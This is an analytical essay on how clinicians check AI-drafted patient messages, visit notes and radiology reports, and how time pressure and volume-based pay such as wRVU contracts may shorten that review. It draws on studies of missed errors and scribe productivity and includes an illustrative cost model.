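The strongest evidence that lack of time is not the only reason reviewers miss errors comes from a simulated inbox. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes,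 for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

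At least 65% of physicians missed each error, but at most 45% sent any one flawed draft unedited, so at least one in five edited each flawed draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counted edits would have recorded those replies as reviewed.

Neither account of the study mentions a time limit. If the physicians worked at their own pace, they missed most of the errors without patients waiting or a clinic running late, and extra review time alone would not have fixed that. They also had to recognise what the symptoms meant in the cases of the blood clot and the diabetic child, as with the earlier reply about nausea.

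But the study doesn't show that time is unimportant. Every physician worked under the same conditions, so there is no hurried group to compare with an unhurried one, and the miss rate of two thirds could have been higher under more pressure. The physicians may also have read the drafts as they read messages in their own crowded inboxes. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors may be so overextended that they eagerly adopt any technology that promises relief. On the other hand, some may have read less carefully because they knew that no patient would come to harm in a simulation.

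Biro and colleagues think complacency played a part, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious errors. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. If complacency is the explanation, physicians using a more accurate tool would miss a larger share of its errors, but patients could still be better off. Suppose the tool reduced the number of flawed drafts from 22 in every hundred, as in this study, to seven, and physicians missed 90% of them instead of two thirds. About six flawed replies per hundred would go out, compared with 15 before.

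### What regular users say they check

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians how much they check AI output. They surveyed 126 professionals at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, of whom 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. More than half of these regular users were residents, and nearly all used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries.

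The regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of the 56 (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected. Only about one in five respondents knew of any hospital guidance on using these tools.

The true rate of checking is probably below 70%, since few professionals like to admit to skipping a safety check. The wording also leaves unclear whether respondents compared the output with the chart. Reading a discharge summary line by line without opening the chart would catch a garbled sentence but not a missing diagnosis, so Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend checking against the source record. A more favourable explanation they offer for the remaining 30% is that experienced users may concentrate on the passages where errors are likely and skim the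 rest.

Users who trusted the AI more said they checked less, though the correlation was moderate (−0.31). Those who had encountered a serious error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among the others. A bad experience may make people more careful, but people who check more also find more errors, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations.

In the survey, users estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day. The researchers think users' reliance on AI may reflect a practical judgement about its usefulness under time pressure, but they did not test whether people with heavier workloads checked less.

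### When hurried people rely on automation less

Other experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, some of them with an automated aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people rely on automation less when time is short. They also cite a study in which time limits strengthened anchoring when people used AI to predict students' performance, and one on consumer prices in which time pressure had no significant effect.

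This may be because using advice takes time. A luggage screener has to look at the aid's answer as well as the bag, and can save a moment by ignoring the aid. Similarly, a staff member in a hurry can easily type "yes, that's fine" to a patient without opening the draft reply. At the New York health system described earlier, staff used only about a fifth of the drafts.

A clinician who ignores an AI scribe's draft has to write the whole note, which takes longer than signing the draft. Time pressure is therefore more likely to increase reliance on AI for visit notes than for luggage screening or short messages, although no experiment has compared them.

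Greater reliance on an aid isn't always harmful. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable. In the letter-search task, Rieger and Manzey found that people using the aid were always worse at detecting targets than the aid would have been alone, however much time they had, so they would have done better to follow it.

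That advice does not apply directly to clinical notes. A detection aid gives one answer, and researchers can measure how often it is right. A note contains dozens of statements, most of them correct, and a clinician who accepts the whole note because most of it is right also accepts any wrong dose it contains. The clinician may also be the only person who knows what is missing. Relying on the software is reasonable only where it has access to everything that matters, and an AI scribe lacks that access if it cannot detect a swollen joint.

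### Testing notes under different patient loads

No published experiment appears to have tested how well practising clinicians check AI-drafted notes when their patient load changes. The pathology study varied the time but not the caseload, and its participants judged a single number. Biro and colleagues used realistic drafts but apparently did not vary the time. As a result, nobody can say how many more errors get through when a clinic goes from 15 patients a day to 20.

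A suitable experiment would randomly assign clinicians to a light or a heavy session of consultations, each with an AI draft. The researchers would plant errors in some of the drafts, including omissions, and count how many remained after sign-off. Planting the errors would also settle in advance what counts as an error, whereas reviewers of real notes can disagree even when they follow the same instructions. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one AI model found failures in 27.8% of the sampled notes and another in 54.8%.

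The researchers would also need to see what clinicians looked at. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey had participants uncover the screen with the mouse, which recorded how much of each image they had seen before deciding. Software could similarly log which passages of a transcript a clinician opened. This would separate clinicians who never looked at the relevant passage from those who read it and still missed the error. More time might help the first group but would probably do little for the second.

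Hospitals could learn something sooner by using records they already hold to compare how the same clinician edits drafts on quiet and busy days. The comparison would be rough because busy days may bring different patients, clinicians may accept more text as they get used to a tool, and edits are a poor measure of checking. An experiment with planted errors would give a clearer answer, but to keep false information out of real patients' records, researchers would have to use simulated patients or intercept each note between sign-off and filing.

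## Pay tied to patient volume

In those experiments, the time pressure came from a limit the researchers set, but in US practice some of it comes from the pay contract, because physicians who see more patients often earn more. Most US healthcare spending is based on fee-for-service payment, which rewards providers for the number of visits, tests and procedures they perform, according to Healthcare Dive's *Could artificial intelligence increase clinician burden?* Mehmet Oz, head of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, complained that it had "rewarded volume over value" when CMS finalized its 2027 payment rule in November 2026.

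### From a billed visit to a bonus

The wRVUs of a service cover only the clinician's work. To calculate its payment for the service, Medicare adds units for practice expenses and malpractice costs, adjusts all three for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. The conversion factor for most physicians was $33.40 in 2026, according to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026).

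Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, describe the typical employment contract as a base salary plus a bonus that depends largely on how many wRVUs the physician accumulates. An office visit of about 15 minutes earns 1.30 wRVUs, and a more complex visit of about 45 minutes earns 2.80.

Suppose a contract pays a bonus of $50 for every wRVU above 4,800 a year. A physician who sees 20 patients a day for 15 minutes each, 220 days a year, collects 5,720 wRVUs and earns a bonus of $46,000. Each visit above the threshold adds $65 to her bonus, or about $4.33 a minute. If she spends two more minutes checking each of her 20 notes and takes that time from visits, she loses about $173 a day, which would reduce her annual bonus to about $7,900.

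The $50 rate is only an illustration, and rates differ between contracts. At Medicare's price of $33.40 per unit, the loss for the same 40 minutes is $2.89 a minute, or $116 a day. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* reports an average cut of 2.31% for most physicians in 2027, which would reduce the daily loss to about $113.

The physician earns 1.30 wRVUs for the visit whether they compare the draft with the transcript or sign it unread, because checking the note is part of the visit. Deborah Edberg, a family physician at the primary care chain Oak Street Health, told a conference panel that she spends "quite a bit of time going back and editing" AI documentation, according to Healthcare Dive. A wRVU contract would pay her no more for doing so. US coding rules provide a partial exception by letting physicians choose the level of an office visit by the total time they spend on it that day,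 including documentation, but two more minutes will rarely be enough to reach the next level.

The daily loss of $173 also assumes that the physician could otherwise fill those 40 minutes with patients. If her appointments are already fixed, she will do the extra checking in the evening and lose free time instead of pay. A colleague on the same contract who expects to finish the year at 4,000 wRVUs has no bonus to lose, so an extra visit would not increase his pay.

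The wRVU values also favour short visits. Three short visits fill 45 minutes and earn 3.90 wRVUs, 39% more than one long visit, and leave the physician with three drafts to check instead of one. Each draft is probably shorter and simpler, but the physician has to recall three conversations.

### Why a reward for one task can weaken another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* in 1991. They considered a worker whose tasks compete for the same time and attention, and an employer who can measure the results of some tasks better than others. If the employer raises the pay for measured results, the worker gives up more pay for every minute spent on the other tasks, and so does less of them. A familiar example is a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores and spends less time on whatever the test leaves out.

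Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even though measured output will then be lower. Their conclusion depends on workers being willing to do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. Many clinicians are, since they already correct AI-generated drafts for no extra pay.

An employer can easily count visits but has little way of seeing whether a physician has checked an AI-generated note. Paying for edits would make things worse, because a physician could collect the money by rewording correct sentences. The economists also suggest dividing the tasks between different jobs and giving the work that is hard to measure to someone whose pay does not depend on volume. A separate reviewer could compare a visit note with its transcript, but would not know about a swollen joint that the physician saw and never mentioned aloud.

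The argument is weaker where checking also brings in money. Most of the clinicians interviewed at Irvine said they edit drafts partly to meet billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. A draft that leaves out the details supporting a complex visit could, at the extreme, reduce the claim from 2.80 wRVUs to 1.30, a loss of $75 at the illustrative rate. A missing allergy does not reduce the physician's wRVUs. Volume-based pay may therefore change what physicians look for as well as how long they look, and a note checked carefully for billing could still contain a wrong dose.

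### A simple model of review time

A small model helps to show how much the value of a minute could matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and its purpose is to make the reasoning explicit. It uses five quantities:

- q is the average number of errors in a draft.
- λ is the speed at which checking finds errors. A check of t minutes catches any given error with probability 1 − e^(−λt). With λ = 1, the first minute finds 63% of the errors and the second finds 63% of those left.
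- h is the harm an uncaught error does, in dollars.
- s is the share of that harm that comes back to the reviewer, as guilt, a complaint or a lawsuit.
- w is what a minute is worth to the reviewer.

The reviewer's total cost per draft is the expected cost of the errors that get through plus the value of the time spent:

cost = qsh × e^(−λt) + wt

Checking is worthwhile until one more moment of it costs as much as it saves, which happens when λqsh × e^(−λt) = w. Solving for t gives the best length of check from the reviewer's point of view:

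t = (1/λ) × ln(λqsh ÷ w)

Suppose there are 20 errors per hundred drafts, each uncaught error does $1,000 of harm, and the reviewer bears a tenth of that harm. Then qsh is $20. The first three rows of the table change only the value of a minute, and the last three change only the quality of the AI. All rows use λ = 1.

| Errors per 100 drafts | Value of a minute | Length of check | Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors per 100 drafts |
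|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.00 | 3.0 minutes | 95% | 1.0 |
| 20 | $2.89 | 1.9 minutes | 86% | 2.9 |
| 20 | $4.33 | 1.5 minutes | 78% | 4.3 |
| 10 | $4.33 | 0.8 minutes | 57% | 4.3 |
| 5 | $4.33 | 0.1 minutes | 13% | 4.3 |
| 4 | $4.33 | None | 0% | 4.0 |

Raising the value of a minute of the reviewer's time from $1 to $4.33 halves the time she spends checking a draft and more than quadruples the number of errors that get through. In this example, she is weighing her time against the share of the harm she bears, not being careless. If she bore the full $1,000 of harm, she would check for 3.8 minutes at the same $4.33 a minute and miss about 0.4 errors per hundred drafts.

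That longer check would not necessarily be better for patients as a whole, because it takes time from other patients, and a clinic with a long waiting list has good reason to value that time highly. The problem is that the reviewer, in deciding how long to check, counts the full value of her own time but only a tenth of the harm.

The lower half of the table is more surprising. Halving the AI's errors from 20 to 10 per hundred drafts leaves the number of uncaught errors at 4.3. The stopping condition shows why, because it can be rearranged to give the uncaught errors per draft:

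q × e^(−λt) = w ÷ (λsh)

The AI's error rate, q, does not appear on the right-hand side. The reviewer stops when so few errors remain that looking for another is no longer worth her time, and that point is the same however many errors there were at the start. With a more accurate AI, she starts closer to that point, so she spends less time checking, but patients get as many errors as before. If the AI makes fewer than 4.3 errors per hundred drafts, she does not check at all, and any further improvement reaches patients in full.

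Making errors quicker to find would help patients sooner. If λ doubled to 2 with 20 errors per hundred drafts, the reviewer would spend 1.1 minutes on each draft instead of 1.5, and uncaught errors would fall by half, to 2.2. Abridge, the AI scribe that Aslim and colleagues studied, might already make errors quicker to find by letting clinicians highlight any part of the note to see the matching passage of the transcript. Like the links in chart summaries, though, this feature helps little with omissions.

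### Which assumptions carry the result

Improving an AI may make its signed notes safer, depending first on the shape of the detection curve. In the model, a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. In practice, a clinician won't notice that a detail is missing from the draft if it is also missing from the transcript and they have forgotten it. If 30% of errors were impossible to find, 10.3 errors per hundred drafts would get through with the worse AI and 7.3 with the better one. Patients would benefit because the better AI would make fewer of these undetectable errors.

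The reviewer must also know roughly how often the AI is wrong and adjust their checking accordingly. A reviewer who always spends a minute and a half on each draft, out of habit or because a rule requires it, will let through half as many errors when the AI makes half as many. Aslim and colleagues found that physicians accepted a larger share of the AI's text unchanged as they gained experience with it. They attribute this to physicians learning to structure their conversations so that the software produces better notes. The same increase would be expected if physicians checked less as their trust grew, and acceptance rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

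Finally, the model treats all errors as equally harmful and equally easy to find. A better AI might stop making obvious mistakes, such as putting a drug's name where the patient's should be, but keep making subtle ones. If it made 10 errors per hundred drafts instead of 20, but each took twice as long to find, the reviewer would hardly check at all and 8.7 of the 10 would get through, twice as many as with the worse AI. But if the remaining errors were more dangerous and the reviewer knew it, she would check for longer.

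Few clinicians make a calculation like this before signing a note, but complacency could have a similar effect. Experiments with planted errors could test whether it would cancel the whole benefit of a better AI, as in the model, or only part of it.

### Payment for each scan

Volume-based pay probably affects checking most directly in radiology, where every examination is a billed service with its own wRVU value. The American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026) lists a proposed value of 1.00 for a CT scan of the arm without contrast dye. At $50 per wRVU, a radiologist who spends ten minutes on each scan earns $300 an hour, and one who spends eight minutes earns $375. A radiologist who saves two minutes can open the next scan in the queue straight away, while a family doctor has to wait for the next patient to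 come in.

AI can save time on a scan by drafting the report, but it can also slow the reading, as it did in the German study of prostate MRI. At that slower pace, a radiologist paid by the scan would have earned 32% less per hour. Such a radiologist has a reason to accept or dismiss whatever the software marks without a proper look.

Pay per scan does not account for the added risk of working faster. The five radiologists who doubled their reporting speed missed far more major findings, but if paid per scan, they would have earned twice as much per hour.

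CMS can also change how much a radiologist earns per minute by revaluing a scan. For 2027, it proposed a new billing code for magnetic resonance angiography (a scan of the blood vessels) that covers the head and neck together. Without contrast dye, the combined scan would be worth 1.77 wRVUs, compared with 2.34 for the two scans billed separately (1.17 each). If the combined scan takes as long to read as the two separate ones, the radiologist would earn 24% fewer wRVUs for the same time.

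### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

A much broader revaluation took effect in January 2026. In a rule published the previous November, CMS (2025) made a 2.5% cut, which it calls an efficiency adjustment, to the wRVUs of most services that it does not value by time. It made the same cut to its estimate of how long the physician takes to perform each service.

According to MGMA's *Work RVU Efficiency Adjustment* (2025), CMS reasons that technology and practice have made these services quicker, so the times behind their values are probably too long. Its examples include diagnostic image interpretation, surgery and orthopaedic services, according to RISE's *6 Things to Know About the 2026 Physician Payment Final Rule*. Office visits, care management and behavioural health services are exempt, as AAMC's *CMS Releases CY 2026 PFS and QPP Final Rule* explains. The cut therefore affects radiologists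 who sign draft reports but largely spares primary care physicians who sign visit notes.

RISE also cites the American Medical Association, which says the adjustment reduces payment for more than 7,000 services, or 95% of those that physicians provide. The 95% presumably refers to types of service, not how often physicians perform them, because the exempt office visits are so common.

Hall Render's *Key Highlights from the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) explains that CMS reached the 2.5% by adding up the productivity adjustments for 2021 to 2025 from the Medicare Economic Index, which tracks inflation in the costs of running a practice. CMS did not time radiologists, so a radiologist loses 2.5% of the wRVUs whether AI halves the reading time or lengthens it. In a letter to congressional leaders quoted by Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS' efficiency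 adjustment*, 34 medical organisations called the adjustment "flawed" and warned of severe consequences for physicians' pay.

Physicians on wRVU contracts could lose pay even where Medicare's payment has risen. The conversion factor for most physicians rose by 3.26% in 2026, so Medicare's payment for the work part of an affected service went up by about 0.7% despite the adjustment. But a wRVU contract usually sets its own rate per unit, and the physician is now credited with 2.5% fewer units for the same work. VMG Health's *How the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Could Affect Physician Compensation Models* (2026) lists the adjustment as one of the three changes in the rule that matter most for physicians' pay. An employer could offset the loss by raising its rate per wRVU by about 2.6%.

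If the employer does not, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day has to read 41 to earn the same, which would shorten a ten-minute read by about 15 seconds. Radiologists may not respond this way. In the model above, a lower rate makes each minute worth slightly less, so the best check becomes about a second and a half longer. But a radiologist with a wRVU target or a mortgage may well read faster to make up the loss. Either effect is small for a single 2.5% cut.

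The cuts will add up if CMS repeats them. In its summary of the proposed 2027 rule, the American College of Radiology says CMS will apply the adjustment every three years, which would make 2029 the next time. For 2027, CMS proposed only to correct a few newly reviewed services whose recommended values were still based on pre-cut figures. KFF attributes most of the 2.31% reduction in the final rule to the end of a temporary increase from Congress and mentions no new efficiency cut. That reduction applies to the conversion factor, so it would affect a physician on a wRVU contract only if the employer passed it on.

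### Conscience, liability and salaried doctors

Clinicians have reasons besides money for checking or not checking a draft. The emergency doctors in Melbourne restored hundreds of details that the AI had left out, and nothing suggests that anyone paid them more for it. The model represents professional conscience as a larger s, because a doctor who would feel terrible about harming a patient bears more of the consequences of an error. Conscience may also work through rules, which the model doesn't capture. A doctor who always checks drugs and allergies, however late the clinic is running, isn't weighing the value of each minute. Higher pay for volume might then shorten the check of everything else but not of those two items.

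Fear of a lawsuit should also encourage doctors to check notes, but the harm from a bad note often appears much later and somewhere else. The invented aspirin allergy might do no harm until years later at another hospital, and the doctor who signed the note might never hear of it. Liability probably has more effect on how carefully doctors check treatment that starts immediately.

There is little direct evidence on how much the pay model matters. The experiments on time pressure varied the time limit, not the contract. The physicians who answered the simulated inbox missed most of the errors, though they were apparently not rewarded for speed. Aslim and colleagues found that physicians billed about 35 more wRVUs a month, worth $1,750 at the illustrative rate, once they had access to an AI scribe. The study did not count errors in the notes or compare physicians on different contracts.

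A simple comparison of salaried and wRVU-paid physicians would be hard to interpret, because physicians who like to take their time may choose salaried jobs. Following the same physicians before and after their employer changes the contract would be more informative. A study could also compare physicians on one contract near the end of the year, when some are just short of the bonus threshold and others cannot reach it. If volume-based pay leads physicians to spend less time checking AI output, the first group should miss more planted errors than the second, provided their schedules are similar.

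Salaries would not remove the pressure. A salaried physician loses no bonus by checking carefully, but her employer may still be paid by the visit and fill her schedule accordingly. Graham Walker, a director at Kaiser Permanente's medical group, told the same conference that the easiest way for a health system to raise revenue is to have clinicians go faster and see perhaps one more patient. If the extra patient takes the time the physician used to finish her notes, she has to check them in her own time, which she may value at more than $4.33 a minute.

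## What happens to the minutes AI saves

A clinician who finishes her notes sooner can check them more carefully, go home earlier or see another patient. She can rarely do all three, because an AI scribe saves only about 16 minutes in eight scheduled hours, roughly the length of one short visit. If most of her colleagues use those minutes for patients, a fuller schedule may start to seem normal, and she would then have to find other time for longer checks.

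The expected pace is the time that a schedule, a target or a colleague's example leaves for checking each draft. For a schedule, it is a simple calculation:

time per draft = (clinic hours − time with patients − other required work) ÷ number of drafts

Suppose an eight-hour day holds 20 visits of 15 minutes, plus 100 minutes of messages, test results and other tasks. That leaves 80 minutes for notes, or four minutes each. If a 21st visit comes entirely out of the time for notes, 65 minutes remain, or 3.1 minutes a note. Seeing 5% more patients therefore cuts the time for each note by 23%.

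A target creates pressure less directly, because the clinician has to work out how many visits it requires and how long each can take. A colleague's example creates pressure even without a rule. If the doctor in the next room signs her last note at five, someone who stays until six to read transcripts looks slow.

### How many more patients clinicians see

Three US studies estimate how clinicians' work changes once they have a scribe. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) covers five academic health systems and is the source of the 16-minute figure. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one of those five systems. The third study is the July 2026 conference draft by Aslim and colleagues.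 All three compare the change among clinicians who received a scribe with the change over the same months among colleagues who had not.

| Study | Setting | Clinicians | Extra visits | Extra billed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Five academic systems, mostly clinicians who opted in | 8,581, of whom 1,809 had a scribe | 0.49 a week (1.7%) | $167 a month at Medicare rates |
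| Holmgren and colleagues | One academic system, physicians who chose to adopt | 1,565, of whom 698 had a scribe | 0.80 a week (2.8%) | 1.81 RVUs a week (5.8%) |
| Aslim and colleagues | One six-hospital network, staged rollout | 1,868 physicians | 5 to 6 a month | About 35 wRVUs a month (15%) |

In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, weekly visits fell in both groups, and the extra half-visit a week reflects a smaller decline among clinicians with a scribe. Before adjustment, their weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8, while the other clinicians' fell from 26.3 to 24.5. The 16 minutes saved is also a difference between the groups. Documentation time fell by about seven minutes among clinicians with a scribe and rose by about seven among the others. These raw averages are rough because the "after" period starts when the first clinician at each institution got a scribe. Still, a clinician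 with a scribe may not feel that she has 16 spare minutes, since part of the benefit is avoiding an increase that her colleagues experienced.

Total time in the health record system fell by 13.4 minutes, so about 2.6 of the 16 minutes went to other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest this could include reviewing documentation for accuracy, answering messages and dealing with test results. After-hours work fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians therefore spent about ten fewer minutes of the working day in the record, but the researchers did not measure what they did instead.

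Some of the apparent saving may be review time that moved to another program. The study measured time in Epic, the health record system at all five sites. One version of Abridge, one of the three scribes used there, has physicians review the draft in Abridge's own web interface before sending it to the record. If any site used that version, the study would not have counted the time physicians spent on that review.

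Observers with a standard timing method can avoid this problem. In Tan (2026), *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation. Total time per patient did not change significantly, but the share of the consultation clinicians spent in eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. The clinicians seem to have given the saved time to the patient in front of them. Lisa Rotenstein similarly said in TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* that the benefit may be a better experience at work rather than going home earlier.

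In the five-system study, clinicians who saved more time did not always add more visits. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes and added 0.18 visits a week, an increase that was not statistically significant. Medical specialists saved less than half as much time but added 0.67 visits. Primary care schedules may already have been full. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 27.6 minutes, added 1.94 visits and did about 20 minutes less after-hours work.

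Extra visits account for about half of the additional billing at UCSF. The percentages in UCSF's summary of the study imply that a typical physician was billing about 31 RVUs for 29 visits a week, so 0.8 extra visits would account for a little under 0.9 of the additional 1.81 RVUs. The rest came from billing more per visit. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether physicians did more in each visit or only coded it more fully. Fuller coding could raise revenue without taking any time from checking, but a longer list of problems and treatments gives the physician more to verify.

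Clinicians may save more time when someone else checks the draft. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a Massachusetts health system where AI drafted the notes and a remote human scribe reviewed and finalised them. *Large Language Models in Surgery*, which appears to cite the same study, reports that after-hours work fell by 41.7% and financial productivity rose by 12.1% within 50 days. The programme had no AI-only group, so the comparison with AI alone is loose. If the human reviewer accounts for the larger savings, checking and finishing drafts must take up much of the time that clinicians don't save with an AI scribe alone.

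### A much larger gain in one network

Aslim and colleagues found that billed work rose by about eight wRVUs a week, more than four times the rise in RVUs at UCSF. The network introduced the scribe in stages and did not tell physicians in advance exactly when they would get it, so the results depend less on who volunteered. That is a strength of the design, but the size of the gain is harder to accept.

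The draft puts the increase at "about 21 percent", but 35 extra wRVUs on a monthly average of 226.8 is 15%. An increase of 21% would be about 48 wRVUs.

The extra visits also do not fully explain even the smaller figure. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits at the two highest levels of complexity. If they added three long visits worth 2.80 wRVUs each and three short ones worth 1.30 each, the total would be 12.3 wRVUs, about a third of the reported gain. Some of the remainder could come from procedures, or from a shift from the second-highest visit level to the highest, which would not change the count of complex visits.

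Physicians used the scribe for only 29 notes a month on average, so the gain comes to 1.2 wRVUs per AI-drafted note. This is almost as much as an extra short visit per note, which is implausible if the scribe saves only a few minutes each time. Something else may have raised output in the same months, or the estimate may be too high. Aslim and colleagues plan a fuller analysis of the health records. They thank Abridge, the scribe's vendor, for administrative support.

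The time saved could more easily explain a small rise in output than a large one. Harrop (2026), writing for the Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), summarises a study of 220 primary care clinicians at a Midwestern health system. The time they saved on documentation grew from about 7% on the first day to 15% by day 150, while wRVUs rose by roughly 2%.

### Why physicians might accept more of the text

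In the draft paper by Aslim and colleagues, physicians kept the AI's note in 29% of sessions and accepted 80 to 90% of the text in those notes without changes. If the kept and discarded notes were about equally long, around a quarter of all the AI's text reached the record unchanged. In the other sessions, physicians may have written their own notes or copied parts of the AI's note by hand.

Hospitals report similar acceptance rates. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) gives about 80% at Yale New Haven Health and 91% in an early trial at Mass General Brigham. The institute treats the Yale figure as a sign that the scribe reduces mental effort, though careless checking would also reduce mental effort.

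Physicians also seemed to accept more text unchanged as they gained experience. The share was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months than in a physician's first month, and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve months.

The rise may be smaller than this, or an artefact of the calculation. The reported increase in primary care is 30.5 points, but the same draft describes acceptance as starting at 80 to 85% and staying broadly stable. A 30.5-point rise from that level would take acceptance above 100%. The baseline probably includes months before physicians had the scribe, when acceptance was necessarily zero. The calculation uses the same number of observations as the draft's comparison of the periods before and after access, which fits this explanation.

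If the rise is real, physicians may have learned to get better drafts, for example by saying "the left knee is swollen" aloud so that they don't have to add it afterwards. Average recordings grew by about three minutes over the year, which is consistent with physicians saying more, though they may also have begun using the scribe for longer visits. Software improvements are a less likely cause, because the analysis adjusts for the calendar month, which should largely cancel out any update that reached everyone at once, and the software does not learn automatically from a physician's edits.

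Physicians may instead have checked the notes less, whether from complacency or because their schedules left time only for a quick sign-off. Aslim and colleagues suggest that experienced physicians also rated the notes more favourably, but the relevant figure measures how often physicians left a rating, not how many stars they gave.

Separating the two explanations requires measurements other than acceptance rates.

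| Measurement over the first year | If drafts improved | If checking weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in drafts before editing | Fall | Stay about the same |
| Errors left in signed notes | Fall | Rise |
| Share of planted errors that physicians correct | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Transcript passages that physicians open | Could fall, if fewer statements look doubtful | Fall |

The two changes could cancel each other out, as in the model of review time, so an auditor would need to measure the drafts as well as the signed notes.

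The network keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, and after that nobody can check a note against what the patient said. Anyone who wants to compare a physician's first month with her twelfth has to collect a sample from each month as it happens.

The growing time savings at the Midwestern health system raise the same question, because clinicians who become skilled with a scribe and clinicians who stop reading closely both finish sooner. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which median documentation time fell modestly while notes grew longer. A clinician who spends less time on a longer note has less time to check each sentence, unless all the time saved came from typing.

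### Radiology reports and insurance claims

A faster report in radiology can change the expected pace sooner than a faster visit note can in a clinic, because the next image is already waiting. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 23,960 X-rays at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois. Radiologists used an AI draft to report half of them. The average time per X-ray was 189 seconds without a draft and 160 seconds with one, or 15.5% less.

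Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the cases found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or in the quality of the text. This is good evidence that AI drafts can speed up reporting without an obvious loss of quality, though a sample of that size could miss a small increase in rare, serious errors. The evidence also comes from radiologists who had not yet had to work to a faster target.

A radiologist who spends 189 seconds on each X-ray reports 19 an hour, and at 160 seconds she reports between 22 and 23. If her department starts to plan for 22, she can no longer use the 29 seconds she saves on a simple image to look again at a difficult one. Her average time per X-ray would be the same as in the study, but she would have less freedom to vary it.

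Doctors' review of automated decisions can become very brief. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system, which was rule-based and did not use generative AI, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for. It passed mismatches to a doctor, who could sign them off in batches.

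Cigna objected that the process only matched billing codes and took place after patients had received care. A doctor may need little time to confirm that a code is absent from a list. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signature could not show that a doctor had considered whether that patient needed the test. Because Cigna's doctors had never met the patients and each denial saved their employer money, the case is a poor guide to how clinicians treat visit notes. It still shows that an organisation can keep a human signature after removing almost all of the time for review.

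### Whether employers have raised visit targets

Much of the concern about higher visit targets is prediction. When the Kaiser Permanente director spoke of seeing one more patient, for instance, he was describing what a health system could do, not what his own had done. Rachel Wilkes of Meditech, which sells health record systems, told Healthcare Dive that some organisations want to fill the saved time with visits and that the decision is theirs. Vendors encourage the idea. Microsoft advertises 13 additional appointment slots per provider a month, about six times the gain that Rotenstein and colleagues measured. Suki, another scribe company, claims that its users see 5% more patients, according to PHTI.

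In Siwicki's *GenAI for documentation helps Lee Health physicians add an extra patient*, the chief medical information officer of Lee Health in Florida says it is "allowing" clinicians to add one patient a day to their schedules. They had added two a week on average. Lee Health chose the pilot's first 20 clinicians partly for their potential to document faster or see more patients, and it was still validating the results. It also claims fewer documentation errors but gives no count.

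Lee Health allowed clinicians to see an extra patient but apparently did not require it, so a clinician could decline and keep the time for her notes. Declining may become harder once most of her colleagues have accepted.

PHTI reports that clinics with scribes at Providence, a large health system in the western US, added more patients to their schedules, but it doesn't say who decided to add them. One health system leader told PHTI that AI and other productivity measures should let nurses spend 41% of their time at the bedside instead of 37%, "empowering them to handle a higher patient load". This describes a plan to turn saved time into more work, but doesn't show that the system has carried it out.

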